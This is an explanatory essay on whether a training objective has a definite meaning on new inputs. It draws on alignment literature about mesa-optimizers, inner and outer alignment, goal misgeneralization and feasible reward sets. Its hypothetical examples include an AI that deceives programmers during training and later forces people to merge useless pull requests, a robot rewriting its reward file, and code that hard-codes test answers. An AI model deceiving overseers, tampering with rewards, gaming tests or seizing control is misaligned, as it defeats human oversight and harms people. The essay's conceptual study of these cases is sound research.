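# Whether a training objective has a determinate meaning beyond the training distribution

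## What does it mean to agree with a training objective on new inputs?

A training objective is the quantity a machine-learning process uses to score candidate models and select among them. Developers choose the objective, such as a penalty for wrong predictions or a reward for finishing a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its score is good. The model is then used in situations that were not part of its training. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often describe what happens in these situations by comparing the model with the objective. They say the model has generalized well if it still "agrees with" its training objective, and has gone wrong if it competently pursues something else. This comparison assumes that the objective has a definite value in the new situations, which is not obvious, because training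 uses only the objective's values on the training data.

### Losses, rewards and averages

A model here is a map from inputs to outputs with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, which the model has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The training pictures are labelled with the right answers. A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters until the loss over these pictures is small. Since a model could memorise the training answers, developers hold back some labelled pictures to test it. These test pictures are also new inputs, but they have labels, so anyone can compute the loss on them and they raise no philosophical problem.

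Written out, the objective for labelled data is an expected loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss on that one example. $D$ is the training distribution, which consists of the situations from which training draws its examples and their frequencies. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, which training estimates from a finite sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that much of modern AI fits this form. When a language model learns from raw text, $\ell$ is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. When a model learns to reason by trial and error, $D$ is a distribution over tasks and $\ell$ is the negative of the model's expected reward on a task.

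Trial-and-error learning of this kind goes by the name of reinforcement learning, and it has its own vocabulary. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work with a mouse that looks for cheese in many different mazes. In slightly altered notation, their standard objective for a policy $\pi$ is

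$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step from a state $s_t$, by an action $a_t$, to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cheese with reward 1 adds about 0.35 to the sum if the mouse gets it at $t = 10$, and about 0.12 at $t = 20$. The inner average is over chance events within a maze $m$, and the outer one is over the training distribution of mazes, $\Lambda$. The whole expression is the expected discounted return.

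People who talk about "the objective" tend to conflate the scoring rule inside these formulas, $\ell$ or $R$, which gives a number for a single case, with the average around it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat loss and distribution as separate ingredients, either of which can be at fault. A cow detector may have exactly the right loss and still fail on cows standing on sand because all its training pictures showed grass. The average can also hide failures in cases that are very rare in training. In their driving example, a model that imitates human drivers a little better on wide, empty roads can get the better overall score while doing far worse at the occasional hazard. Off-distribution situations include both those that the training distribution lacks and those that it almost never produces.

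To measure how a model performs off-distribution, we replace $D$ or $\Lambda$ with a new distribution and recompute the average. The scoring rule must have values for the new cases, and these can't be worked out from the old average. Suppose two reward functions agree on every step that is possible in the training mazes and differ elsewhere. Every policy then has the same $V^R(\pi)$ under both, because the steps on which they differ never enter the sum. This hardly matters for cows on sand, since everybody knows what the label should be, but it matters a good deal when the definition of success depends on the objective itself.

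### Base objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) brought the issue into alignment research with the definitions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They study trained models that are themselves optimizers. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through settings of the parameters. The network it produces can also be one, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

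Two criteria are then in play. The base objective is the one by which the training process selects among possible models; it is another name for the training objective, and in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the trained model ranks its own possible outputs. Developers specify the base objective, or train a model to compute it. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training. (One criterion ranks models and the other ranks outputs, which already makes "agreement" between them a less simple notion than the word suggests.) On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer acts optimally by its own lights, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

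$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\,|\,\theta)\big]$$

The training process picks the parameters $\theta^*$ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score.

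A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on possible future data from testing, deployment or further training.

Their illustration is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if reached a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

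In these mazes it is equivalent to another objective:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if reached something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The trained agent now enters a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It is robustly aligned if it reliably goes to the blue door, and pseudo-aligned if it reliably goes to the red objects. It might also wander without reaching either, which would be a failure of ability and would reveal little about its objective.

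### Where the puzzle enters

The verdict on the agent at the blue door depends on $O_{\text{base}}$ having the value 1 there. It does, because Hubinger and colleagues wrote the rule down in words that cover doors of any colour. For a toy example that is a perfectly good stipulation. An actual training run, though, contains the rewards that the training process paid out, and it paid none for blue doors:

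| Where the agent ends up | Reward paid in training | "Reached a door" | "Reached something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a red door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In an empty corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At a blue door | none | 1 | 0 |
| At a red object that is not a door | none | 0 | 1 |

Many more rules than these two would fit the upper half of the table.

The formal definitions in the literature tend to hide this gap. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as a function on all valid states and actions, so by definition it has a value everywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the data that the learning algorithm works with, which in many reinforcement-learning methods is a record of steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. This record is finite, and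 it lacks both the blue-door mazes and every move that the agent could have made in a red-door maze but never did.

When a program computes the reward, developers can run it on a new maze and see what reward it gives. If people give the rewards instead, there may be no such program to run. The forum post *Pop quiz* says that nobody knows what rewards the evaluators "would have" given in situations that did not come up, so the question has no answer until one chooses a particular counterfactual.

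Another forum post, *[Probably a noob question]*, applies the worry to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. Its base objective could be to predict the next word of any text, to predict the next word assuming the text is typical of the Internet in 2019, or to predict the next word only for text drawn from the training dataset. The last reading is closest to what OpenAI did, but it makes pseudo-alignment impossible by definition, because a model can't disagree with the objective on inputs where the objective has no value. Robust alignment would then mean only agreement on the training data.

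The same problem arises without the idea of a mesa-optimizer, which is hard to apply because it is hard to establish whether a given network searches internally. Langosco and colleagues look only at behaviour, comparing the intended objective with the one the agent appears to pursue. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns low reward there because it appears to pursue a different goal. Calling the reward low again assumes that a reward is defined in the new environment. In one of their experiments, an agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line and is then tested in a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They write that an agent that goes for the gem has misgeneralized its goal "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The training rewards don't settle whether that condition holds, because they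 fit "yellow" as well as they fit "line".

Several authors have noticed the dependence and handled it differently. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later set of definitions, calls an agent robust if it performs well on its base objective even off-distribution, but a reviewer of the post objected that it is unclear what "well" means there. *Outer vs inner misalignment* accepts that its simplest definitions require someone to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment. This is easy enough when the only change is from playing Go against a program to playing against a person, but the essay concedes that under a large change there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward in exactly those mazes where the intended goal and its rival lead to different behavior, because their method needs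 one. They suggest that future work might instead treat the true goal as underspecified in such cases.

The stipulation adds an extension of the training objective, which is a rule that assigns values in new situations and matches the objective's values in training. If training supplied values $r(x)$ for the cases $x$ in a set $T$, an extension is a function $\hat{R}$ on some larger set with $\hat{R}(x) = r(x)$ for every $x$ in $T$. "Reached a door" and "reached something red" are both extensions of the rewards in the red-door mazes. A claim that a model agrees with its base objective off-distribution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which extension the model agrees with.

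### Three separate questions

Arguments about the blue door easily slide between three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

Whether the objective has a value in the new situation is a question about the objective alone, so one could ask it before training any model. The answer might be clear if a program computes the reward. If the reward depended on the judgement of people who never considered the case, the answer might be disputed, or there might be no answer.

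A trained network placed in a blue-door maze will do something, whatever anyone thinks about the objective, but the training data need not determine what it does. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the parameters can both do well in training and differ on new data. Which of them a developer gets depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a learning method to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. So a reward program might return a definite 1 at the blue door while training leaves open whether the agent goes there. Conversely, every agent from a given training process might head for blue doors even though nobody can say what reward the evaluators would have given. A commenter on *Pop quiz* argues that a reward nobody gave in training has no causal influence on the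 final model, whether or not its value is known, and so is a poor basis for classifying the model's failures.

Even if the objective has a value on every input and the model matches it on all of them, the model may still behave badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that many human drivers roll through stop signs, so a car that matched the objective "drive as people do" on every road would roll through them too. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this by separating the outer alignment problem, which is the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intentions, from the inner alignment problem, which is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* rejects this division. It treats the loss as a chisel that shapes the model, so there is no more reason to expect the model to resemble the loss than to expect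 a carving to resemble the chisel.

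## Does the training signal itself say what counts on new inputs?

Some training signals return a number for a new case at once. Others return nothing until a person has looked at the case and formed an opinion. Even a number may not be worth much, since a program can return values that its own author would disown. Seven common signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Does it return a value on a new input? | Where does it stop applying? | Would anyone stand behind the value? |
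|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward program | Yes, for any state in its input format | Outside its simulator | Its author, for the cases the author thought about |
| Fixed set of labels | No, until somebody adds a label | After the last labelled example | The annotators, for the examples they saw |
| Next-token prediction loss | Only if the text already continues | At any prompt whose continuation nobody has written | Hardly applicable: the "right" answer is whatever came next |
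| Human ratings | Only if a person rates the input | Where raters can't follow the output or can't judge freely | The rater, at the time |
| Learned reward model | Yes, for any text it can take in | No sharp limit, but it gets less reliable far from the rated examples | Nobody, unless people check |
| Automatic tests | Yes, for any attempt at the tested task | At tasks without tests, and at behaviour the tests don't exercise | The tests' author, for the behaviour tested |
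| AI grader with written rules | Yes, for nearly anything | Where the rules are vague or conflict | The rules' authors, for the rules; often nobody, for a particular grade |

### From the simulator to the street

A hand-written reward program looks like the easiest case. For a simulated delivery robot, it might be

$$R(s) = 1 \text{ if } \lVert p_{\text{robot}} - p_{\text{door}}\rVert < 0.5 \text{ metres, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

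The simulator stores the two positions as coordinates, so the program still returns 0 or 1 if developers move the door, block the pavement or put the robot on a roof. This is why people rarely argue about failures in simple games. Rohin Shah's *Pop quiz* (2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to fetch a coin. A program computes the reward, so everyone agrees on what the reward would be in a level not used in training.

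On a real street, no variable holds the position of the door, so somebody has to supply it, perhaps with a satellite receiver, or with a camera and a network that recognises doors. Suppose the robot stands in the right building on the wrong floor. The program returns 1 with the receiver, because the map coordinates are within half a metre of the door, and 0 with the camera, because it shows somebody else's door. Either device would reproduce every reward from a simulator in which all the houses had one storey. The developers surely meant the right floor, but nobody could learn that by reading the program.

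The street also contains things the simulator had no variable for, such as a toddler sitting on the steps. Once someone fits a door sensor, the program returns a number on the street too, but that number depends only on the distance to the door. It would be odd to read a 1 as approval of whatever the robot did to get past the toddler.

"The reward program" can also refer to two different things. *A misalignment taxonomy* separates the reward function as an abstract algorithm that judges states from a particular copy of it, such as the output of one Python file. The two agree as long as the file is unchanged. If the robot rewrites the file so that it always returns 1, the abstract rule still gives 0 for an undelivered parcel, but the file gives 1. In his 2022 essay *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo puts such cases in a separate category, tampering, because neither "outer" nor "inner"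 seems right to him.

### Labels and text

A fixed set of labels covers only finitely many inputs. In the example of cats and dogs, the loss is defined for every pair of answer and label, but a new picture comes without a label. Anyone could supply one for most pictures of pets. A fox is harder to label, and whoever labels it "dog" adds something to the objective that the original labels didn't specify.

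Sometimes the input doesn't determine what the label ought to be. A commenter on John Wentworth's post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* imagines a system that learns to predict cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to show whether the patient has cancer, so with unlimited data, identical scans would have different labels. The system does best by choosing the more frequent label. Suppose that 60% of the patients with a certain scan have cancer at the hospital that supplied the training data, but only 40% do at the hospital that buys the system. Then the best answer for that scan is "cancer" at the first hospital and "no cancer" at the second.

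The loss for next-token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one) is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With $p = 0.5$ the loss is about 0.7, and with $p = 0.01$ it is about 4.6. The loss can be computed for any existing text, including text that wasn't in the training data. But if a user has written only the first half of a letter to a landlord, there is no actual next token after that half, so the loss can't be computed there.

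*[Probably a noob question]* adds a stricter reading to the three readings of GPT-3's objective above. The objective might be to predict the next word only for passages GPT-3 happened to see in training, weighted by how often it saw them. One reply accepts that there is then "no fact of the matter" about the training signal for any other passage, and treats this as harmless. People can still discuss what signal GPT-3 would have received if the passage had been in its training data, as long as they don't expect the actual world to contain the answer.

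Another commenter on the same post would drop the question and have developers say what sort of model they want and why they expect training to produce it, whatever technically counts as the base objective. The commenter's reason is that much of the optimism about language models in particular rests on the hope that they will generalize in better ways than by maximizing predictive accuracy. A model that still minimized its prediction loss on every new prompt would therefore not be what people were hoping for. That seems right, and it limits the value of extending the prediction loss perfectly to new inputs.

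### Judges, human and artificial

Human ratings cover a new input only when somebody rates it, and the rating depends on who the rater is and the conditions they work under. *A misalignment taxonomy* includes among its sources of misalignment graders who make mistakes, graders with too little time or knowledge, and a pool of graders that doesn't represent the people it is supposed to. These problems affect training ratings too, but those ratings were at least made and recorded. For an input that no one rated, "the rating" could mean that of a hurried student, a specialist with plenty of time, or a majority of some larger population.

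A learned reward model supplies values for inputs that people never judged. Developers collect human judgements, often choices between two answers, and train a network to give higher numbers to the answers that people preferred. The network then returns a number for any text that fits its input. For a text unlike those that people judged, the number depends on how this network happened to generalize, because the reward model's own training signal had no value there either. Two reward models can fit the same judgements about equally well and still rank strange answers differently. Developers may stipulate that the number from their particular network *is* the objective. The objective then has a value on every text, but hardly anyone would defend the value it gives to a page of gibberish.

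Models are often trained to write code using automatic tests. A test might check that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. It scores any function the model submits, including one that recognises this list and returns a stored answer, but the score covers only the tested task. When the model later works on a customer's project, there may be no tests, or tests whose results don't affect any reward.

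This makes it awkward to describe a deployed model that cheats. Calling it "reward hacking" suggests that the model scores highly on something, and it is hard to say on what. *steve2152's shortform* offers several substitutes, including "loophole-finding" and a much longer phrase about generalizing from training that rewarded cheating. steve2152 points out that the longer phrase contains a hypothesis, that the model would not be cheating now if training had offered no chance to cheat successfully. The hypothesis may be false, but a description in terms of past training at least lets people test it.

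An AI grader, a language model that grades answers by written rules, can grade the widest range of inputs. Suppose one rule forbids help with illegal acts, and a user asks about something that is legal in one country but illegal in another. Someone has to decide which country's law counts before the rule can be applied. The grader will return a grade, which in effect makes that decision, and the people who wrote the rule may never learn of it. *A misalignment taxonomy* also mentions this problem, as misclassification by an automated grader that a human would not have endorsed.

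In these examples, signals that cover more inputs tend to have weaker human endorsement. A reward model or an AI grader scores inputs far beyond those that people checked. Labels and ratings usually reflect someone's actual opinion, but they exist only for the inputs that person judged. Many real reward processes combine a human opinion with a mechanical record of it, and it may then be unclear which of the two to extend to new inputs.

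### The pull-request case

Shah's main example has this form. An AI system learns to write pull requests on demand. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which takes effect when someone merges it. Human programmers check whether each pull request is useful, and if it is, they merge it and the AI receives a reward. They judge correctly throughout training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

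Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether this story showed outer or inner misalignment, and a majority said outer. He also gave them a longer version in which the AI had noticed that it was in training, and wrote useful requests to trick the programmers while it planned to take over the world. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But the longer story only adds information to the shorter one, so if the longer story is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one can't clearly be outer misalignment and is at best ambiguous. The researchers quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. Shah guesses that people tend to answer "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the model's thinking, although most failures that matter involve both.

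The shorter story has no settled answer because nobody has said what the objective was. It could be how well the request implements the desired feature, as judged by a human programmer. It could also be the probability that the programmer chooses to merge. The training record fits both:

| | "Useful, as judged by a programmer" | "The programmer clicks merge" |
|---|---|---|
| Useful request, in training | high | high |
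| Useless request, in training | low | low |
| Useless print statement, on the farm | low | high |
| Resulting diagnosis | inner misalignment | outer misalignment |

If the objective was usefulness, the AI scores badly on it at the farm. This is inner misalignment, because the objective was fine but the AI came to pursue something else. If the objective was the click, the AI scores extremely well, and this is outer misalignment, because the objective itself was bad. The AI's parameters, its history and the farm are the same under either diagnosis.

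The two differ in which counterfactual they use. Suppose someone takes the print statement back to the office where training took place and asks a programmer there whether the change is useful. The programmer says no and doesn't merge it. Suppose instead that everything on the farm stays as it is, and someone reconnects the machinery that used to issue the rewards. It registers a merge and issues a reward. Both are natural ways to complete the sentence "the reward would have been ...". In training they always gave the same result, because the programmers merged the useful requests and only those.

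The narrowness of the job adds to the confusion, because a reward for writing good code seems complete without a clause against enslaving programmers, and one is inclined to leave that to the training process. For a system capable of enslaving them, the missing clause looks like a serious flaw in the reward. Developers could decide in advance which of the two objectives they mean and how much the reward has to cover. That would settle whether a failure lies in the reward or in the training process, but it would not change the resulting AI if they gave the same rewards for the same pull requests.

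### Three ways to sort failures

Shah considers three ways of sorting failures into outer and inner, and doesn't like any of them.

One way to classify misalignment compares three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between ideal and design is outer misalignment, and a gap between design and revealed is inner misalignment. As the table shows, the design objective has no agreed value at the farm, so even someone who knew everything that happened could not tell which kind of misalignment had occurred there.

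Another way to classify failures is to look only at feedback that somebody actually gave. A failure counts as outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and as inner if that feedback was good but the model still generalized badly. This is an improvement because nobody has to imagine rewards at the farm. It also helps developers choose a remedy, since they can correct bad feedback and respond to bad generalization with more varied training data. Comparing objectives gives worse guidance, because correcting a reward that is wrong only on inputs outside training doesn't change the trained system.

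Some counterfactuals remain, however, because judging whether the feedback in a training situation was good may require knowing what the reward would have been for an action the AI didn't take. Shah's example is a pull request that leaves out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. The word "good" is a bigger problem. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both versions of the farm story are inner misalignment, since the programmers approved only useful requests. If it means rewarding good outputs *that the AI chose for the right reasons*, the version with the scheming AI becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded useful requests that were part of a deception. The shorter version becomes ambiguous again, because it doesn't include the AI's reasons. With thousands of judgements, some will also be wrong, and it isn't clear how many wrong ones make a failure outer,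 a problem that comes up in the comments.

The remaining option is to ask whether a failure's root cause was mainly incorrect rewards or the learning method's inductive biases. Intuitively, this handles mixed cases better, but Shah objects that many failures have no single root cause.

His advice is to stop sorting and to use the distinction, if at all, to structure a plan. Developers would choose a definition of good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the AI would act badly and correct its behavior there, for instance by adding those situations to training. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes an interview in which Paul Christiano expresses a similar view. He doesn't think one can look at a system and pick out an outer part and an inner part, and he mostly uses the words for a particular two-step strategy, whose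 first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want well enough.

I think we lose less by accepting this than it seems. The farm is just as bad whatever we call it, and a plan can specify what developers should do about feedback and new situations without assigning a value to every possible input. But we can no longer claim that a model has departed from its objective just because it misbehaves in a new situation.

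### Looking for causes instead

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo reaches the same difficulty from a scheme with four outcomes. A policy that performs well in training moves to a new environment, where it may behave incompetently, competently and desirably, or competently and undesirably with either high or low reward. High reward for bad behaviour indicates outer misalignment, and low reward indicates inner misalignment. The scheme therefore depends on the reward in the new environment, but Ngo concedes that a large shift leaves many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, "even for human evaluators", and that this blurs the distinction. This matters because Ngo worries most about large shifts, such as from simulation to the real world or from one task to another.

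He proposes asking instead what caused the misbehaviour. If the policy isn't trained in the new environment, its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received earlier and how it generalizes from them, not on anyone's opinion about the reward in the new environment. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner if inductive biases were.

The rewards and the learning method both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected rewards had a large effect, and clearly inner if the learning method favours the bad behaviour so strongly that almost no change of rewards would have helped. Techniques that trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples might make this measurable. The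 boundary would move as methods improve, which Ngo regards as an advantage. For example, if developers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions, more failures will count as outer.

At the farm, this gives a fairly clear answer as long as "incorrect" refers to the outputs. The programmers made no mistakes, so there are no incorrect rewards to blame, and the failure is inner. But the same measure could count the failure as outer, because a modest change, such as withholding rewards from requests that the AI wrote with deceptive intent, might have prevented the farm. Whether the original rewards were then "incorrect" again depends on what the programmers were supposed to reward. The causal approach needs a standard of correctness only for the training cases, which is much less than a value for every possible situation. It explains where a failure came from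 but leaves open whether the model matches its objective.

### Asking the evaluator afterwards

A commenter on *Pop quiz* objects that developers often know what reward they would have given in a new case, because they can run the reward function or reward model on it, or ask the human labellers.

This reply is good for a program or a reward model, provided that the new case fits the input format and developers treat the output as the objective. It is weaker for people, because a labeller who hears about the farm makes a new judgement, perhaps with more information than in training and under different instructions. It is a separate question whether that judgement could be the correct standard. We also have to choose a counterfactual again when we decide whom to ask, because a free programmer in the office and a captive on the farm will answer differently.

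The same commenter's more radical point is the one mentioned earlier, that a reward nobody paid had no influence on the model. To see how strong this is, take two reward programs that return the same number at every step the agent takes in training, and differ elsewhere. Start two training runs from the same parameters $\theta_0$ and with the same random numbers. Each update has the form

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, g(\theta_k, B_k)$$

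where $B_k$ is the batch of steps and rewards from round $k$, $g$ is the direction of change that the algorithm computes from them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The first batch is the same in both runs, so $\theta_1$ is the same. The two agents therefore act alike in the next round and collect the same rewards, which makes $\theta_2$ the same, and so on to the end. If one program would have returned a low value at the farm and the other a high one, two identical models now have different diagnoses.

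Shah accepted this as another reason to distrust the comparison of objectives. It does show that the unpaid reward can't explain why the model built the farm. It doesn't show that such a reward is useless as a standard. A traffic code may contain a definite rule for roundabouts even if a learner never met one during lessons. The rule played no part in forming the learner's habits, and an examiner can still fail the learner for breaking it. The reply and the counter-reply are therefore less opposed than they look. Where a definite rule exists, developers can use it to assess a model in new situations, but they need something else to predict or explain what the model does there. (If training continues after deployment, rewards in new situations do affect the model, from the moment somebody pays them.)

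### Definitions that need the missing values

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which Evan Hubinger published in November 2020, gives the most systematic set of definitions, and they depend heavily on those values. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. It is intent aligned if the best policy for the goal it appears to pursue would be impact aligned, so an intent-aligned agent can still make honest mistakes. An objective function is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective.

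Impact alignment requires only a judgement about actions. Outer and inner alignment both depend on the training objective, and the phrase "infinite data" in effect gives that objective values on inputs outside training. Hubinger explains the phrase as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. In the comments, Ngo asked whether he meant every data point it *could* encounter, since otherwise a model could succeed by memorising a finite list of answers. Hubinger said no, because "could" would introduce a counterfactual that is hard to define. He wanted the best answer on every input the model actually receives at any point. Another commenter replied that a model could still get perfect loss by memorising the answers to those inputs, and that this is not what anyone means by an aligned model.

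For reinforcement learning, Hubinger, who wrote the definitions, confirmed that he meant the situations in deployment too, and agreed that this "gets tricky". He then wrote that "the original reward function might not really be well-defined over the whole world", and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such situations. This problem affects the real-world deployments for which people most want to use his definitions.

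Ngo tried to supply the missing values by appealing to what is natural, in the discussion under Wentworth's post. The post treats evolution as a training process that selected humans for reproductive success, and it classes birth control as an outer alignment failure. The pill didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so being willing to use it didn't reduce our ancestors' reproductive success, and success in that environment poorly predicted success in the present one. More generally, Wentworth holds that if the training process fully optimizes, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer failure.

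Ngo objected that training never reproduces deployment exactly, so nearly every problem after deployment would count as an outer failure. He preferred to call bad behaviour an outer failure if the training reward function, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded it highly. The natural generalisation of reproductive success to a world with the pill is presumably still the number of descendants. Birth control scores badly on that measure, so it no longer counts as an outer failure. This reverses the diagnosis, as happened at the farm, and here there is no evaluator to ask. The word "natural" helps little at the farm, because "useful" and "merged" are both short, ordinary descriptions of what the programmers rewarded.

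*[Probably a noob question]* makes the more cautious suggestion of admitting that the base objective is ambiguous, listing the reasonable readings, and basing the argument for worrying about inner alignment on models that depart from *every* one of them. The ambiguity also supports that argument, because anyone who expects a model to pursue what it was trained for has to say which reading they mean, and may then have to concede that the model could plausibly end up with one of the others. This approach keeps the concept usable in clear cases, but it doesn't settle the case of the farm, which satisfies one reading perfectly.

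The remaining proposal is to make the objective well defined from the start. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* stresses that the base objective scores whole systems, so one can posit a function $J(\pi)$ that scores everything a complete policy $\pi$ would do, including in rare states that training never samples. Training rewards are then only limited evidence about $J$. The alignment problem splits into choosing a $J$ whose best policies are desirable and finding a policy that actually scores well on it.

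Defining $J$ requires a formal model of the world, because $J$ has to specify what would happen if the policy acted. That brings back the problem of the simulator and the street. We can at least bound the error. If the model's probabilities for whole histories under a given policy are within 1% of the true ones (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event), then a disaster can be at most one percentage point more likely in reality than in the model. But if the model can be off by 1% at every step, the guarantee over 100 steps weakens to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percentage points. An AI that can tell the model from the world could also behave well in the model and badly in the world.

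Even this proposal requires a choice when applied to the pull requests. A commenter on *Pop quiz* describes two candidates for the scoring function. It might be an average over the thinking programmers do when they evaluate pull requests under normal circumstances, in which case training sampled it too narrowly. Or it might be the physical process of people interacting with the AI's actions and clicking "merge", in which case training sampled it well enough but it was the wrong thing to optimize. The commenter leans towards the physical process but calls the scoring function ill-defined in both cases. They find the distinction between choosing an objective and optimizing it really useful only when a program computes the objective and people agree on what it would return.

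## How many objectives fit the same training data?

Suppose two developers disagree about how to read the reward for reaching a blue door, but their readings match on everything that happened in training. They can't settle the disagreement by examining the trained agent, because the agent would have been the same under either reading, as the comparison of two reward programs above showed.

### Identical updates

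That comparison followed only the model's parameters. A training program may also keep running averages of past updates and a stock of old experience, but these match in the two runs as well, because the program computes them from the same steps and the same rewards. Nothing about the finished network can therefore depend on which reward was "the" objective, and that includes its internal representation of doors as well as its behaviour in new mazes. If two rewards $R$ and $R'$ agree on everything that training meets, whatever the random numbers, they also produce each possible network $\theta$ with the same probability. Bayes' rule then gives

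$$\frac{P(R\mid\theta)}{P(R'\mid\theta)} = \frac{P(\theta\mid R)}{P(\theta\mid R')}\cdot\frac{P(R)}{P(R')} = \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

so someone who thought $R$ twice as likely as $R'$ before opening up the network should think so afterwards.

For the condition to hold, the rewards must agree on what the clumsy early versions of the agent did as well as on what the final version does. If developers compare several saved versions on a few blue-door mazes and keep the one with the highest reward, the rewards in those mazes also affect the result. Some methods also use the slope of a reward model, meaning how much the reward would change if the output changed slightly. For these methods, the rewards' slopes must match as well as their values. For example, the rewards $a$ and $a^2$ are both 1 at $a=1$, but their slopes there are 1 and 2, so the updates differ.

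### Four rules for two gaps

Suppose the red-door mazes also contain blue curtains, and the agent gets no reward for reaching one. The training data then includes red doors with reward 1 and blue things that aren't doors with reward 0, but no blue doors and no red things that aren't doors, such as red keys. If a reward has to be 0 or 1, there are four ways to assign rewards to the two missing kinds of object.

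The agent now enters a maze with a blue door 3 steps away and a red key 5 steps away, and the episode ends when it reaches either. With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ at the door and $0.9^5 = 0.590$ at the key:

| What earns the reward | Blue door | Red key | Return of walking to the door | Return of walking to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a door | 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
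| Being red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.590 |
| Being either | 1 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Being both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking to the door is optimal under "door" and "either". It is also optimal under "both", since nothing in this maze is worth anything under that rule. If the agent is pursuing one of the four objectives, its walk to the door therefore rules out only "red". An observer could separate "door" from "either" by swapping the distances, so that the key is 3 steps away and the door is 5. An agent pursuing "either" would then walk to the key, while one pursuing "door" would still walk to the door.

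In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call such a collection of equally plausible rewards the feasible set. They study reward learning, where an algorithm infers an unknown reward from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback. Each piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and the overlap of these sets contains the rewards that fit all the feedback. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the overlap and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much worse the result would be if the pick were wrong.

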